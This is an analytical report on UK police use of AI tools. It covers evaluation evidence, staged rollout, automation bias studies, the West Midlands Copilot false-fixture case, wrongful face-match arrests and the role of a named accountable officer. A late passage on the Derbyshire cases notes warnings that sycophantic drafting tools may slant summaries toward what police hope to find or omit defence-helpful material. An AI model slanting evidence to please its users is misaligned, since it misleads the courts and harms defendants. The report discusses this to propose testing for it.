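The College has been running several evaluations that should help, but few results seem to be public. In July 2025, it began studying CoPA, an assistant that answers officers' questions from approved guidance. The study covers Greater Manchester Police and British Transport Police, compares CoPA's accuracy with that of other assistants, and was due to finish in March 2026.

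Two more studies, both from the College of Policing, were due in April. *Evaluation of object recognition software in policing* covers three forces that use AI to search video. It plans case studies and a cost-benefit analysis that includes the time needed to load footage, but its published plan does not mention a control group. *Review and process evaluation of AI digital investigation tools* says that most forces' own evaluations suggest productivity gains, but that wider adoption needs "more robust impact evaluation". The project was to produce options for such an evaluation rather than carry one out. Two months after the review was due, the government announced a national rollout of tools for much the same work.

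No results from these three studies appear to be public. A fourth, the College of Policing's *Evaluation of AI enhanced supervision of stop and search*, was due in June 2026. It covers six forces testing software that helps sergeants review officers' written reasons for a search. One of the forces, British Transport Police, also developed the software.

The College of Policing has published useful evaluations of other technology. Its *Police video response provides faster and better investigations* reports that a trial of video appointments in Avon and Somerset shortened cases by more than a week. The trial also brought benefits worth over £110,000 in a year, mostly because officers travelled less. These results are more informative than projections like the one in BetaNews' *UK police trial AI system to support frontline officers with procedural advice*, which reports that an assistant tested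 by Humberside Police could save more than 23,000 officer hours a year.

### The case for moving faster

Waiting for better evidence can also do harm. In the kidnapping case that ministers often cite, AI took three hours to review footage that would have taken one officer 100 eight-hour shifts, which is far too long when a victim's life may be in danger. In another case, AI translated Romanian data equivalent to 500,000 e-books, more than translators could have read in any useful time, and the leads it produced led to the arrest of an organised crime gang.

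Paperwork delays justice in ordinary cases too. The Home Office cites an estimate that officers spent about 532,000 hours in 2022–23 on disclosure and case files for cases that prosecutors then decided not to pursue. The College of Policing's *Scoping, risk and commissioning* tells forces to count the cost of not using a tool. In *Launch of PoliceAI realised to “speed up investigations and fight crime”*, Sims quotes Blair Gibbs, director of the Police Foundation think tank, who wants PoliceAI to bring in outside experts and "make fast decisions".

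Testing a tool on a few hundred closed cases takes much less time than passing a law. Sir Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police commissioner, argues that police cannot wait for legislation on each new technology. That is not a reason to skip the test. Parliament is slower than software development, and a law written for one product could soon be out of date, but a general law could require testing without naming any product.

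The kidnapping case is good evidence that AI can find something useful quickly. Officers could check what it found. But ministers chose the case because it went well, so it does not show how often such searches fail. It is also weak evidence for AI-written disclosure schedules, where the main danger is an omission that nobody notices. The harm that delay can cause is a strong reason to allow urgent searches for leads early, provided that an officer checks every hit and nobody relies on an empty result.

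Adopting a tool faster can also mean its failures take longer to correct. Prosecutors may have to recheck a few thousand cases if the tool fails in ten forces, but tens of thousands if it fails in 43, and the courts are already struggling with a backlog.

### Expanding in stages

Forces cannot all install and learn a new tool in the same week, so many will have to wait anyway. If the order is random, those still waiting can serve as a control group at little extra cost. PoliceAI could expand a disclosure tool as follows.

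| Stage | Where | Result needed to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Up to ten forces | Fewer serious omissions than in schedules by experienced officers |
| First expansion | Ten more forces, chosen at random | Similar accuracy in the new forces, and time saved compared with forces still waiting |
| General use | All remaining forces | Serious errors stay below a published limit in monthly checks |

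A tool that saves time but does not meet the accuracy standard would go back to its developers. If it is accurate but saves no time, forces could stop paying for it, unless it improves the work in some other way. If a tool works only for simple cases, forces could expand its use for those cases only.

Every software update needs a retest, because passing one stage is little evidence of how the next version will perform. Testers can run the old and new versions on the same closed cases and examine those where the results differ. Suppose the new version corrects 12 serious errors and introduces five. This is only weak evidence of improvement, since a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in seven if the versions were equally good. Testers should also examine the five new errors closely, because they might all come from interviews with children.

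Many products share a few underlying models, so a single update could change tools in dozens of forces at once. Suppliers' contracts should require notice of updates and let forces keep the old version until the new one passes testing. A tool can also become less accurate without an update, as slang, phone apps or the mix of crimes changes, so forces need regular checks as well as checks after updates.

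Those checks need enough cases to be useful. Suppose 1% of a tool's drafts normally contain a serious error, and a fault raises this to 3%. A force that checks 100 drafts a month and suspends the tool after finding four serious errors has about a one in three chance of catching the change in any month. A national check of 300 drafts a month that suspends the tool after seven serious errors would catch it about four times in five. It would also suspend a sound tool in about 3% of months, which is tolerable if staff can do the work themselves for a few days.

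Before the rollout, PoliceAI should publish the conditions for withdrawing the tool and the name of the person who must act on them. One confirmed case of invented evidence reaching a court could trigger an immediate suspension, without waiting for the monthly figures. Forces would also need to record which cases each version was used on, so that prosecutors could find and recheck them.

A force can realistically withdraw a tool only if it can still work without it. A force that has moved its disclosure officers to other jobs may keep using a faulty tool because nobody is left to write the schedules. The government also wants the planned National Police Service to buy technology once for every force, which adds to the problem. Its contracts would need a right to cancel after a failed test, and forces would need to keep enough trained staff to take the work back.

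## Do human checkers catch the machine's mistakes?

Most safeguards around these tools end with a person reading and approving the output. The Northumbria researchers found that this human in the loop often exists in name only. Even people who check carefully miss many errors, and how many depends on the kind of error, how rare it is and how hard the software makes it to disagree with the output.

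### What the experiments found

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested 2,784 crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for pay) in the United States. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with one figure that an AI had supposedly copied from it, and the participant had to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and modelled the wrong ones on mistakes that real language models had made.

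| Error in the AI's figure | Share of participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| A slip in the number, such as a confused digit | 82% |
| A real number from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| A number that broke the rules on what to count | 31% |

Participants could catch the first two kinds by comparing the figure with the table on the same screen. To catch the third, they had to understand the rules, which were also on the screen. A police reviewer faces a similar difference between a misspelled street name and a statement that leaves out something the prosecution must prove. The experiment used only ten tables, so each percentage depends heavily on the particular tables chosen.

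People also rejected correct figures, and in one table only 21% of participants accepted the AI's correct figure. The researchers scored everyone on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure, and average accuracy was between 66% and 68%. Someone who rejected all seven without reading them would have scored 57%.

The experiment also varied the conditions at random. Half the participants had to enter the right number whenever they rejected one, and this small extra effort made them reject fewer figures and let more errors through. They also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not fall. A bonus of 75p for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, though a larger or more attainable one might have. It also did not matter whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong.

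Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Participants who liked AI and automation overlooked more errors, while sceptics caught more but also rejected more correct figures. However, fewer than half the participants answered the attitude survey, and the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain the result.

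The experiment has two larger limits when applied to policing. Nobody did the task without AI suggestions, so it shows how many errors people miss but not how many they miss *because of* the AI. The AI also made errors far more often than a police force would accept in a working tool. An officer who has approved 200 good drafts in a row may read the next one less carefully than these participants did.

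Studies of public employees have found mixed results. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues gave Australian passport staff lists of candidates produced by face-matching software, much like the lists police operators see. The staff made errors on more than half of the lists for adults and did no better than untrained students. Specialist facial examiners did about 20 percentage points better. British police rely on the same kind of check to remove false matches.

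Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert, which is evidence against a special deference to machines. But the last experiment took place shortly after a national scandal over wrongful accusations of benefit fraud, in which an algorithm had played a part, and this may have made the civil servants unusually wary. The comparison would also miss overtrust in the algorithm if participants trusted the human expert just as much.

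*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but slightly worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The losses came mainly in tasks that required a decision. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination tended to beat both, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results less accurate than the AI's alone.

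The AI in those experiments is now several years old, but the results suggest that human checking gets harder to do well as tools improve. A reviewer who is worse than the tool at spotting a false match will sometimes override a correct answer. This isn't enough reason to remove the reviewer, since a person may notice a rare disaster that average results hide, but the agency should find out what the review adds.

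### How many errors survive

To illustrate the effect of review, suppose an agency processes 10,000 outputs with one of two tools, and its reviewers check the better tool's outputs less carefully.

| | Weaker tool | Better tool |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with an error | 1,000 (10%) | 100 (1%) |
| Share of errors that reviewers catch | 80% | 20% |
| Errors that survive | 200 | 80 |

The better tool is still better after review, but its advantage shrinks from 10:1 to 2.5:1. The 20% is a guess, because nobody appears to have measured how far police reviewers' attention falls as a tool improves.

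A more accurate tool could let more errors through if reviewers check it less carefully. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 errors and reviewers catch 80% of them, leaving 200. If the agency switches to a tool that makes 500 errors and reviewers catch fewer than 60% of them, more than 200 will remain. In general, the surviving error rate is *e*(1 − *c*), where *e* is the tool's error rate and *c* is the share of errors that reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 80% of the old tool's errors, a new tool is certain to be an improvement only if it makes less than a fifth as many.

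The harm a tool does depends on how many errors survive checking and how likely each one is to do damage. Prosecutors who have found a tool reliable for months may stop opening the source files, and a defence lawyer may see no reason to ask for them. In the example, the better tool would do more harm overall if each of its surviving errors were more than 2.5 times as likely to do damage as one of the other tool's.

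Reviewers of the better tool would correct only 20 outputs in 10,000. A manager who saw that figure might conclude that the tool was almost perfect, although it would have made 100 errors.

### The match that never took place

West Midlands Police had many chances to catch a false claim from a chatbot. In October 2025, Birmingham's safety advisory group, which brings together the council, police and others, advised that no fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should attend a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. A police report to the group said that Maccabi had last played in the UK on 9 November 2023, against West Ham United, but there was no such match. Secondary accounts disagree about which fixture was invented, but the parliamentary and inspectorate records both give this one.

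In a letter to MPs, Craig Guildford (2026), then the chief constable, traced how the claim spread. In a police operation, the "gold" commander sets the strategy and the "silver" commander turns it into a plan.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 September 2025 | An intelligence manager uses Microsoft Copilot to find Maccabi's last UK match and emails the result to the silver commander, whose plan then includes it |
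| 17 September | The manager includes the match in a briefing to the first gold meeting |
| 16 October | The safety group decides to exclude away fans |
| 23 October | The match appears in the police's written report to the group |
| 1 December | Lord Mann tells MPs that the match never happened |
| 9 January 2026 | The chief constable learns that Copilot had been used |

The intelligence manager had the best chance to stop the error, and could have done so with a list of past fixtures. Football officers usually look up earlier matches in a national policing system. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), that system held nothing on Maccabi playing in Britain, and an MP asked why the search had not ended there. But a missing entry did not prove that a match had never happened. Maccabi had played at Chelsea and Stoke, and the system had no entry for those matches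 because nobody had recorded any incidents.

The silver commander had the claim about a match at West Ham for nearly seven weeks before it reached the safety group. A call to the Metropolitan Police, which would have policed the match, would have shown that the claim was false. Guildford said the force did not call because the item was irrelevant, according to the UK Parliament transcript of 1 December. The claim may have survived because the passage mentioned no trouble at the match, which gave officers little reason to look into it. But Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, argued that if officers had believed the match took place, they should have asked how the fans behaved there.

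The force also had a formal process for validating intelligence, but the report partly bypassed it. Some of the material had never gone through the force's intelligence structure, according to the chief inspector of constabulary's letter to the Home Secretary, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026). The commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report.

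The safety group was the last outside check. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) criticised it for not challenging the police evidence enough. However, the group first decided to exclude the fans a week before it received the report containing the false match, and Cooke found that the police had not included the false match in their oral briefing on 16 October. It therefore cannot have influenced the original decision, but members had the report when they reconsidered that decision on 24 October. The false match had also been in the silver commander's plan when the police chose what to recommend.

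Lord Mann corrected the error 87 days after the Copilot search. He follows football closely, had been to Maccabi's match at Chelsea, and knew that West Ham had played the Greek club Olympiacos that night. Guildford, who had ordered a review of the report before the hearing, immediately accepted the correction, but he blamed "social media scraping" and denied that the force had used an AI search. On 6 January he told MPs, "We do not use AI," and attributed the error to Google. He learned three days later that the force had used AI, after one of its members had told inspectors that the match was "an AI hallucination".

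Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report, including the match. Some of the others, which exaggerated the violence by Maccabi fans in Amsterdam in 2024, were more damaging. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of these claims also came from a Copilot query, but at least one did not. The report said that 5,000 Dutch officers had been deployed, a number that Guildford later called a "professional assumption". The Dutch police told inspectors it was 1,200.

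Cooke blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to accept whatever fits an existing belief. That explanation covers the human errors as well as the chatbot's. Automation bias is a less convincing explanation for the senior officers, because nothing in the record suggests they knew a machine had supplied the match. According to the committee, the use of Copilot was unauthorised and the manager's superiors did not hear about it at first. Reviewers can't check AI text more carefully if they can't tell it from other intelligence.

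The police watchdog, the IOPC, said in August 2026 that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer, which is a separate question from why the checks failed.

### Arrests after a face match

American police have arrested innocent people after face searches in cases where ordinary detective work could have cleared them. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) identified at least eight such arrests, including the first three below. The New York Times reported the fourth in August 2025.

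| Person arrested | Place and year | What a check would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | New Jersey, 2019 | He was about 30 miles away, sending money |
| Robert Williams | Detroit, 2020 | The person who picked out his photo had not seen the theft |
| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit, 2023 | She was eight months pregnant, and nobody had described the robber as pregnant |
| Trevis Williams | New York, 2025 | He was about eight inches taller than the man the victim described |

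Police did make one check in several of these cases by putting the suspect's photograph in a line-up. In Robert Williams's case, they showed the line-up to a security contractor who had only watched the shop's video. She was comparing his face with the same footage the software had used, so her choice added almost no new evidence.

Even an eyewitness is a weaker check when the suspect comes from a face search, because the software has searched a huge database for someone who looks like the offender. Suppose the suspect has a 50% chance of being the offender, and a witness picks out the true offender 60% of the time. If the witness would pick an ordinary innocent person from the line-up only 10% of the time, a positive identification raises the chance of guilt to about 86%. If the witness would pick an innocent lookalike 50% of the time, it raises the chance to only about 55%.

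Detectives therefore need evidence that does not depend on the face, such as phone records, fingerprints or a receipt. The Post examined records from 23 police departments and found that 15 had arrested people after a match without any such evidence. Detroit's 2024 settlement with Williams forbids arrests based only on a face match, or on a match followed by a line-up. Most known cases came to light through lawsuits and journalism, so they show which checks police skipped but not how often a match leads to a wrongful arrest.

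### Testing the reviewer with the tool

A police force that tests only the software leaves out the officers who are meant to check its output. Ogbonna and colleagues recommend that evaluators find out whether officers exercise the "final say" or defer to the output. The most direct method is to plant errors and count how many the officers catch.

To measure how many mistakes officers catch, testers can take closed cases with a reliable reference answer and plant mistakes from the tool's error log in the drafts. They should include omissions and altered meanings as well as invented facts, and report the catch rate for each type. Officers should know that tests take place but not which drafts contain planted errors. Airport security uses a similar method when it adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. In a live pilot, someone must remove every planted error before the draft enters a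 real case file.

The planted errors also have to be about as rare as real ones, so the test has to be large. If officers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. At a realistic error rate of 1%, those 50 errors would have to be spread over 5,000 drafts. A hundred officers could check 50 drafts each, but at least half of them would see no planted error. Such a test can measure the group's vigilance, but it gives almost no information about any one officer.

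Many agencies already record how often staff override a tool. That number is of little use until someone checks whether the overrides were right. In the next example, two reviewers each see 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and each reviewer overrides 100 outputs.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden | 80 | 10 |
| Correct outputs overridden | 20 | 90 |
| Wrong outputs approved | 20 | 90 |
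| Wrong decisions in total | 40 | 180 |

Reviewers A and B both override 10% of the machine's outputs. Reviewer A reduces the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 40, while Reviewer B raises it to 180, as would be expected from overriding outputs at random. Both would score equally against a target for overrides.

Review time is a useful measure only at the extremes. An officer who approves the summary of a two-hour interview within a minute cannot have compared it with the recording. But a longer review does not necessarily mean better checking. In the crowdworker experiment, participants spent about 55 seconds on a figure whether it was right or wrong, and whether or not they judged it correctly. After allowing for other differences, Beck and colleagues found that slower participants caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Ogbonna and colleagues add that work may slow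 down at first because officers are learning to question the output, so an early lack of time savings can be a good sign.

A force also needs to know what its officers would have done unaided. Testers can randomly divide closed cases among three groups: officers working alone, the tool working alone, and officers reviewing the tool's output. If officers with the tool do worse than officers alone, the tool is doing harm, even if officers approve its work in good faith. If they do no better than the tool alone, the review takes up officers' time without improving accuracy. Officers should not see the same case twice, because they would remember it.

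### Which design changes help

Forces can make checking easier, but the arguments for most of the proposed remedies are stronger than the evidence. At a November 2025 workshop, participants who tried AI video summaries strongly preferred time-stamped bullet points to polished prose. One said that readers given a story tend to infer things from it. Ogbonna and colleagues therefore want summaries to record, for example, that a suspect entered a room at 5:03pm, not that the suspect walked in "suspiciously". An officer can use the time stamp to find the event in the video. But nobody at the workshop measured whether officers caught more errors with bullet points. A list can also omit an important event, leaving the officer with no time stamp to find it by.

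Linking each claim to its source has the same limit. It makes an invented fact easier to catch, but only if the officer follows the link. The crowdworkers already had the source table in front of them, and about a fifth still missed the simplest errors. Calder and colleagues note that a model that cites documents from a repository hallucinates less but can still retrieve the wrong material or misstate it. A citation could make such a false claim look better supported than it is. To catch omissions, a force would do better to have officers read a random sample of the full source.

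The West Midlands case suggests a simpler addition: label every claim with its source and who has verified it. A "Copilot, unchecked" label beside the West Ham match might have prompted the silver commander to look it up. The label would have to stay with the claim when someone copied it into a new document. A label would not have helped if the manager had hidden the source.

Another remedy is for reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other ways of making people think first, in an experiment with 199 participants. These designs reduced overreliance on wrong AI advice more than simply explaining the advice did, but participants liked them least. The method suits face matching, where an operator can note the suspect's distinctive features before opening the candidate list. For a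 witness statement, it could take up most of the time the tool saves. An officer could instead list the few most important facts from the interview, then check the draft against them.

Ogbonna and colleagues want PoliceAI to require "deliberate frictions" that make officers engage with an output. Where the software adds this effort is as important as how much it adds. In the crowdworker experiment, people let more errors through when only a rejection required extra work. A screen with a one-click approval button and a long form for objections would create the same imbalance. Approval should take at least as much effort as rejection. For instance, the software could ask the officer to confirm the time in the recording that supports each key fact before approving.

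A second reviewer catches a smaller share of errors than the first if the errors that one person misses are hard for others too, as they usually are. In the earlier example, 200 of the 1,000 original errors survived the first review, and a second reviewer who independently caught 80% of them would leave 40. But if everyone catches the easy half of the original errors and each reviewer catches only 60% of the hard half, the first reviewer still leaves 200 and the second leaves 80. More errors will survive if the second reviewer is less careful because a colleague has already signed. Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, found that two-person crews in a flight simulation did no better than individuals at avoiding automation bias errors. A second reviewer is more useful when working from the source without seeing the first one's verdict.

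Choosing better reviewers may help more than adding more of them. Ogbonna and colleagues would give experienced officers priority, partly because they know what to ask. But experience offers only partial protection. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read breast scans with AI suggestions, some of them false. The most experienced were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 46% when it was false. The least experienced fell from 80% to 20%. A force might also avoid relying only on the officers who championed the tool, because the crowdworkers' attitudes affected their results.

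Even good reviewers may lose their skill if they stop doing the work themselves. A study of colonoscopies at four Polish centres, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), found that doctors working without AI detected precancerous growths in 28% of patients before it was introduced and 22% afterwards. The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so other changes may explain part of the fall. To prevent something similar in policing, Ogbonna and colleagues recommend that officers periodically complete tasks without the tool. No trial yet shows how often police would need to do this. The practice would also help the force test the tool, since each statement an officer writes unaided provides a new comparison with the machine's work.

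## Why name an accountable person, and what must that person be able to do?

Liberty wants every AI-assisted decision to have "a named, accountable human behind it and clear consequences for misuse". Catching errors cannot be the only reason for human sign-off, because reviewers miss too many of them. Cardoso (2026) makes the campaign's case in *Police use of AI*, arguing that AI systems will produce errors but cannot be held to account for them, so both the decision and the liability must rest with a person.

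Besides a named accountable person, Liberty wants officers to understand how a tool works, where it fails and what the law expects of them when they act on its output. Each system would have to keep a traceable record of how each decision was made. Anyone affected would have a right to know that AI was involved and to get enough information to challenge the result.

### The argument for a name

When police arrest someone, they owe that person a reason. That reason must come from someone who can explain it, reconsider it and face consequences for lying or failing to check. Software can't do any of that. Even if a tool is right 999 times in 1,000, the person affected by its one error still needs someone to explain why the police came and correct the mistake.

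Nobody had that role in Angela Lipps's case. Jeffrey Vagle's essay *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (2026) opens with her arrest on 14 July 2025, while she was babysitting at home in Tennessee. Facial recognition software had linked her to bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Although she had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, she spent more than five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges on Christmas Eve. The police admitted "a few errors", including relying on a partner agency's use of AI, but did not apologise for her time in jail.

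In this case, somebody ran the search, somebody passed on the result, prosecutors brought charges, and officers in two states held her. Each could assume that someone else had checked. If one named detective had been required to certify in writing, before the arrest, what evidence other than the face match placed her in North Dakota, the lack of such evidence might have stopped the case.

Supporters of a named person usually give several reasons at once. Some are claims about justice, and others are predictions about safety.

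| Reason for naming a person | Kind of claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody can answer questions in court | Mostly justice | The person knows how the evidence came about |
| Evidence keeps a traceable origin | Both | The force keeps the source material and the AI's output |
| The affected person knows whom to challenge | Justice | Somebody tells them that AI played a part |
| Personal responsibility gives a reason to check | Safety | Accountable people really do check better |

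Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer writing in Police Professional, lists what a defence lawyer might ask about AI-assisted evidence: what information the officer gave the system, what came back, whether anyone compared every claim with the original evidence, and whether anything was added, removed or altered. Only a person can answer these questions on oath. Asking the chatbot is a poor substitute, because it may generate a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it produced its first answer.

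The justice claims hold even if the human adds no accuracy. A defendant is entitled to question the evidence whether or not the officer who signed it is better than the software at spotting mistakes, so the experiments on automation bias do not refute these claims. But the claims do require that the named person at least be able to give a reason for picking the suspect. An officer who can say only that the computer picked the suspect has not given one, and questioning that officer does not help the defendant challenge the evidence.

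Responsibility as a motive for checking is a different sort of claim, because it could turn out to be false.

### Does accountability make people check?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and the interface. The best-known experiments behind the idea are more than 25 years old.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had students do a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer automation errors. Accountability for narrower goals, such as responding quickly, did not bring the same benefit. A police force that records how many statements an officer completes per shift, but not how many were right, is holding the officer accountable for speed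 rather than accuracy.

The result for professionals was weaker. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that imposing accountability made no significant difference to their performance. But pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Either way, printing an officer's name under a statement is closer to imposing accountability than to the feeling of accountability that went with better checking.

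Who asks the questions also matters. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the psychology research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* and concluded that people think more self-critically when they know beforehand that they will answer to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and how they reached the decision, and whose views they don't know. People tend to tell an audience what it wants to hear if they know what that is, and to defend what they did if they have already committed themselves.

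Policing often meets neither condition. A detective may know that a supervisor wants a charge, and a defence lawyer's questions come months after the detective signs. A colleague could instead pick a few approved drafts at random each week and ask the officer to show where each key fact appears in the recording. That would be much closer to the conditions that worked.

No published trial appears to have tested any of this on police officers reviewing AI drafts, though one would be fairly cheap to run. A force could tell half its reviewers, chosen at random, that a colleague will question them about a sample of their approvals, and plant errors in the drafts both groups review. The trial would need about 150 planted errors in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 75%, and more if the same officer saw several of them. Until someone does this, the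 safety argument for naming an accountable person rests on studies of students and pilots, and on a plausible guess about how people behave.

Heavy personal liability could even make the tools less safe, because an officer who expects punishment for admitting a mistake has a reason to hide it. To address this problem in American aviation, NASA has run a confidential scheme for reporting errors since 1976, and the regulator generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional breach. Police forces need the same kind of reports to learn what their drafting tools get wrong. On 13 October 2026, the IOPC warned that officers were at risk of "accidental" AI misconduct. That warning may make officers more careful, but it may also make them less willing to report mistakes. Liberty calls for consequences for *misuse*, and that wording leaves room to treat an honest, promptly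 reported mistake differently from deliberate misuse.

### Blame in the wrong place

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that in complex automated systems, the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame when the whole system fails. According to a summary by EPIC, an ethnographers' organisation, this protects the technology at the operator's expense.

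One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the aircraft. The pilots made fatal mistakes, but they also had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and years of automation had given them few chances to learn what to do when it failed. "Pilot error" is a poor description of that lack of preparation.

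Elish's concern is with people who had limited control over what the system did, and how much control a reviewing officer has depends on the task. An officer approving a statement from a 20-minute interview can listen to the interview, and so has a good deal of control over whether a false detail gets through. Blaming that officer for a false detail may be fair, if the force allowed enough time to check. An officer who signs a disclosure schedule based on AI summaries of 10,000 messages can't read them all and has no way to notice a message the summaries left out, so blaming that officer for the omission would be a clear case of a moral crumple zone.

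Suppliers can leave the blame with the people who use their tools. The ACLU says Axon promises a great deal for its report-writing software but leaves officers to carry the burden when something goes wrong. Axon offers a setting that inserts nonsense sentences into drafts, which officers must find and remove, but the ACLU says departments often don't use such safeguards. The ACLU compares the situation to that of B-17 bomber pilots in the Second World War, who kept raising the wheels after landing when they meant to raise the flaps. Reprimands had little effect because the two controls sat side by side and felt alike. Giving the controls different shapes largely solved the problem.

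Harm can occur even when the reviewer does everything right. In October 2025, police in Baltimore County, Maryland, handcuffed a teenager named Taki Allen after an AI gun detector mistook his crisp packet for a weapon. School safety staff had already reviewed and cancelled the alert, but the head teacher missed the cancellation and the police came anyway. Making the reviewer personally liable would have achieved nothing here. Stewart, in *A Doritos Bag, a Police Response, and an AI Accountability Crisis*, wants accountability to start with leaders instead of blame falling on the staff below them.

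In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveys 41 such policies and argues that they require oversight the evidence suggests people can't reliably provide. The policies also do harm, because a government can defend a faulty tool by pointing to the person who supervises it. The tool then gets less scrutiny without being fixed, and the vendor and the agency that chose it can shift responsibility to the supervisor. Green proposes that agencies be required to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adoption.

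This is the most serious objection to Liberty's slogan, but it has less force against Liberty's whole programme, which would require independent testing before any use. The danger is that a government might accept only the demand for a named person. Naming someone for every decision costs almost nothing and can start immediately, whereas testing a tool on several hundred closed cases costs money and may produce unwelcome results. A minister who adopted only the name could say that the campaigners had got what they asked for, and the outcome would be what Green describes.

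Vagle worries about the opposite failure, in which nobody is held accountable. People come to treat AI output as an unbiased "view from nowhere", and a department that arrests the wrong person can then blame the software, even though software has no legal or moral agency. Vagle calls this an accountability sink, and argues that it works because AI produces ignorance as well as knowledge. Users cannot see how the system reached its answer, and a single "best" answer hides alternatives that a person searching the records might have found.

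The essay is convincing about the temptation but offers no measure of how often departments give in to it. It also puts too much weight on the software's opacity. A detective could have cleared Lipps without understanding the face-matching algorithm, by asking where she was on the day of the fraud. The software's manufacturer had said that trained officers must find independent corroboration. Officers can be excused for not knowing why the software chose a face and still be at fault for not looking for other evidence.

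### When the human is the source of the harm

These arguments all assume an honest human and a fallible machine, but a detective in Derbyshire is alleged to have used AI to get the result he wanted. Irish Legal News' *England* reports allegations that he had a chatbot prepare victim impact statements and case summaries for prosecutors, and that he told it to make the statements as powerful as possible and to produce material likely to support a charge. One source said he had used "good-sounding words" to reach outcomes he believed were right.

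A second Derbyshire investigation became public in October. The county had approved Microsoft's Copilot in May 2025 for tasks such as drafting and summarising, provided officers did not enter operational, sensitive or personal data. According to TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026), a senior detective is accused of breaking that condition and of using Copilot to form policy decisions, assess risk and justify decisions in criminal investigations. Daily News, a digest of other outlets' stories, describes this officer as a detective chief inspector and the case as separate from the first, though the fuller reports do not state this explicitly.

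| | Criminal investigation | Misconduct investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Who is investigating | Derbyshire Police | IOPC |
| Allegation | Perverting the course of justice by creating evidential material with AI | Gross misconduct in using Copilot for investigative decisions |
| Public since | June 2026 | October 2026 |
| Latest reported status | Officer suspended; no charges as of late August | Officer has received a misconduct notice; no finding |

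Nobody has proved any of this. In its statement in Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026), the force refers to "an allegation" and an "alleged use of AI systems", and a TechRadar opinion piece still called it alleged misuse on 12 November. The Crown Prosecution Service is talking to defence lawyers and the courts about the affected cases. It has not disclosed how many convictions are under review, and a review does not mean a conviction is unsafe.

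If the allegations against the first detective are true, a rule requiring a named person would not have prevented the harm, because the person signing would have been the detective who was directing the AI tool. The name would still have helped afterwards, because investigators who know which officer prepared a file can look for that officer's other cases, and a review of convictions has to start with those.

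Testing the tool beforehand might have missed the problem too. A drafting tool can pass a test on 300 closed cases with neutral instructions and still slant a summary when an officer asks it to, and it may do so without being asked. Tech Policy Press' *Will AI Sycophancy Contaminate Law Enforcement* warns that systems designed to please their users could slant summaries towards what police and prosecutors hope to find, or label too little material as helpful to the defence. It recommends that independent evaluators test for this.

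A simple way to test whether officers can steer the tool is to give the locked version the same closed case twice, once with neutral instructions and once with a note that the officer is sure the suspect did it. If facts that favour the suspect disappear from the second summary, the tool is too easy to steer. The force could then set the instructions itself and prevent officers from writing their own, which is much easier with a purpose-built drafting tool than with an open chatbot.

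### What the person needs

If an officer has no control over what they sign, making them accountable only decides who gets the blame. For the signature to mean anything, the officer needs at least the power to refuse, enough time, the original material, suitable training and a record of what the AI produced.

An officer can refuse a draft only if there is another way to get the work done. If a force has dropped its old template, or counts hand-written statements against an officer's targets, officers have a formal right to refuse that they can't use in practice. A force can check for this in its own figures. If officers have approved 20,000 drafts and never rejected one outright, either the tool is exceptionally good or officers don't feel able to reject its drafts.

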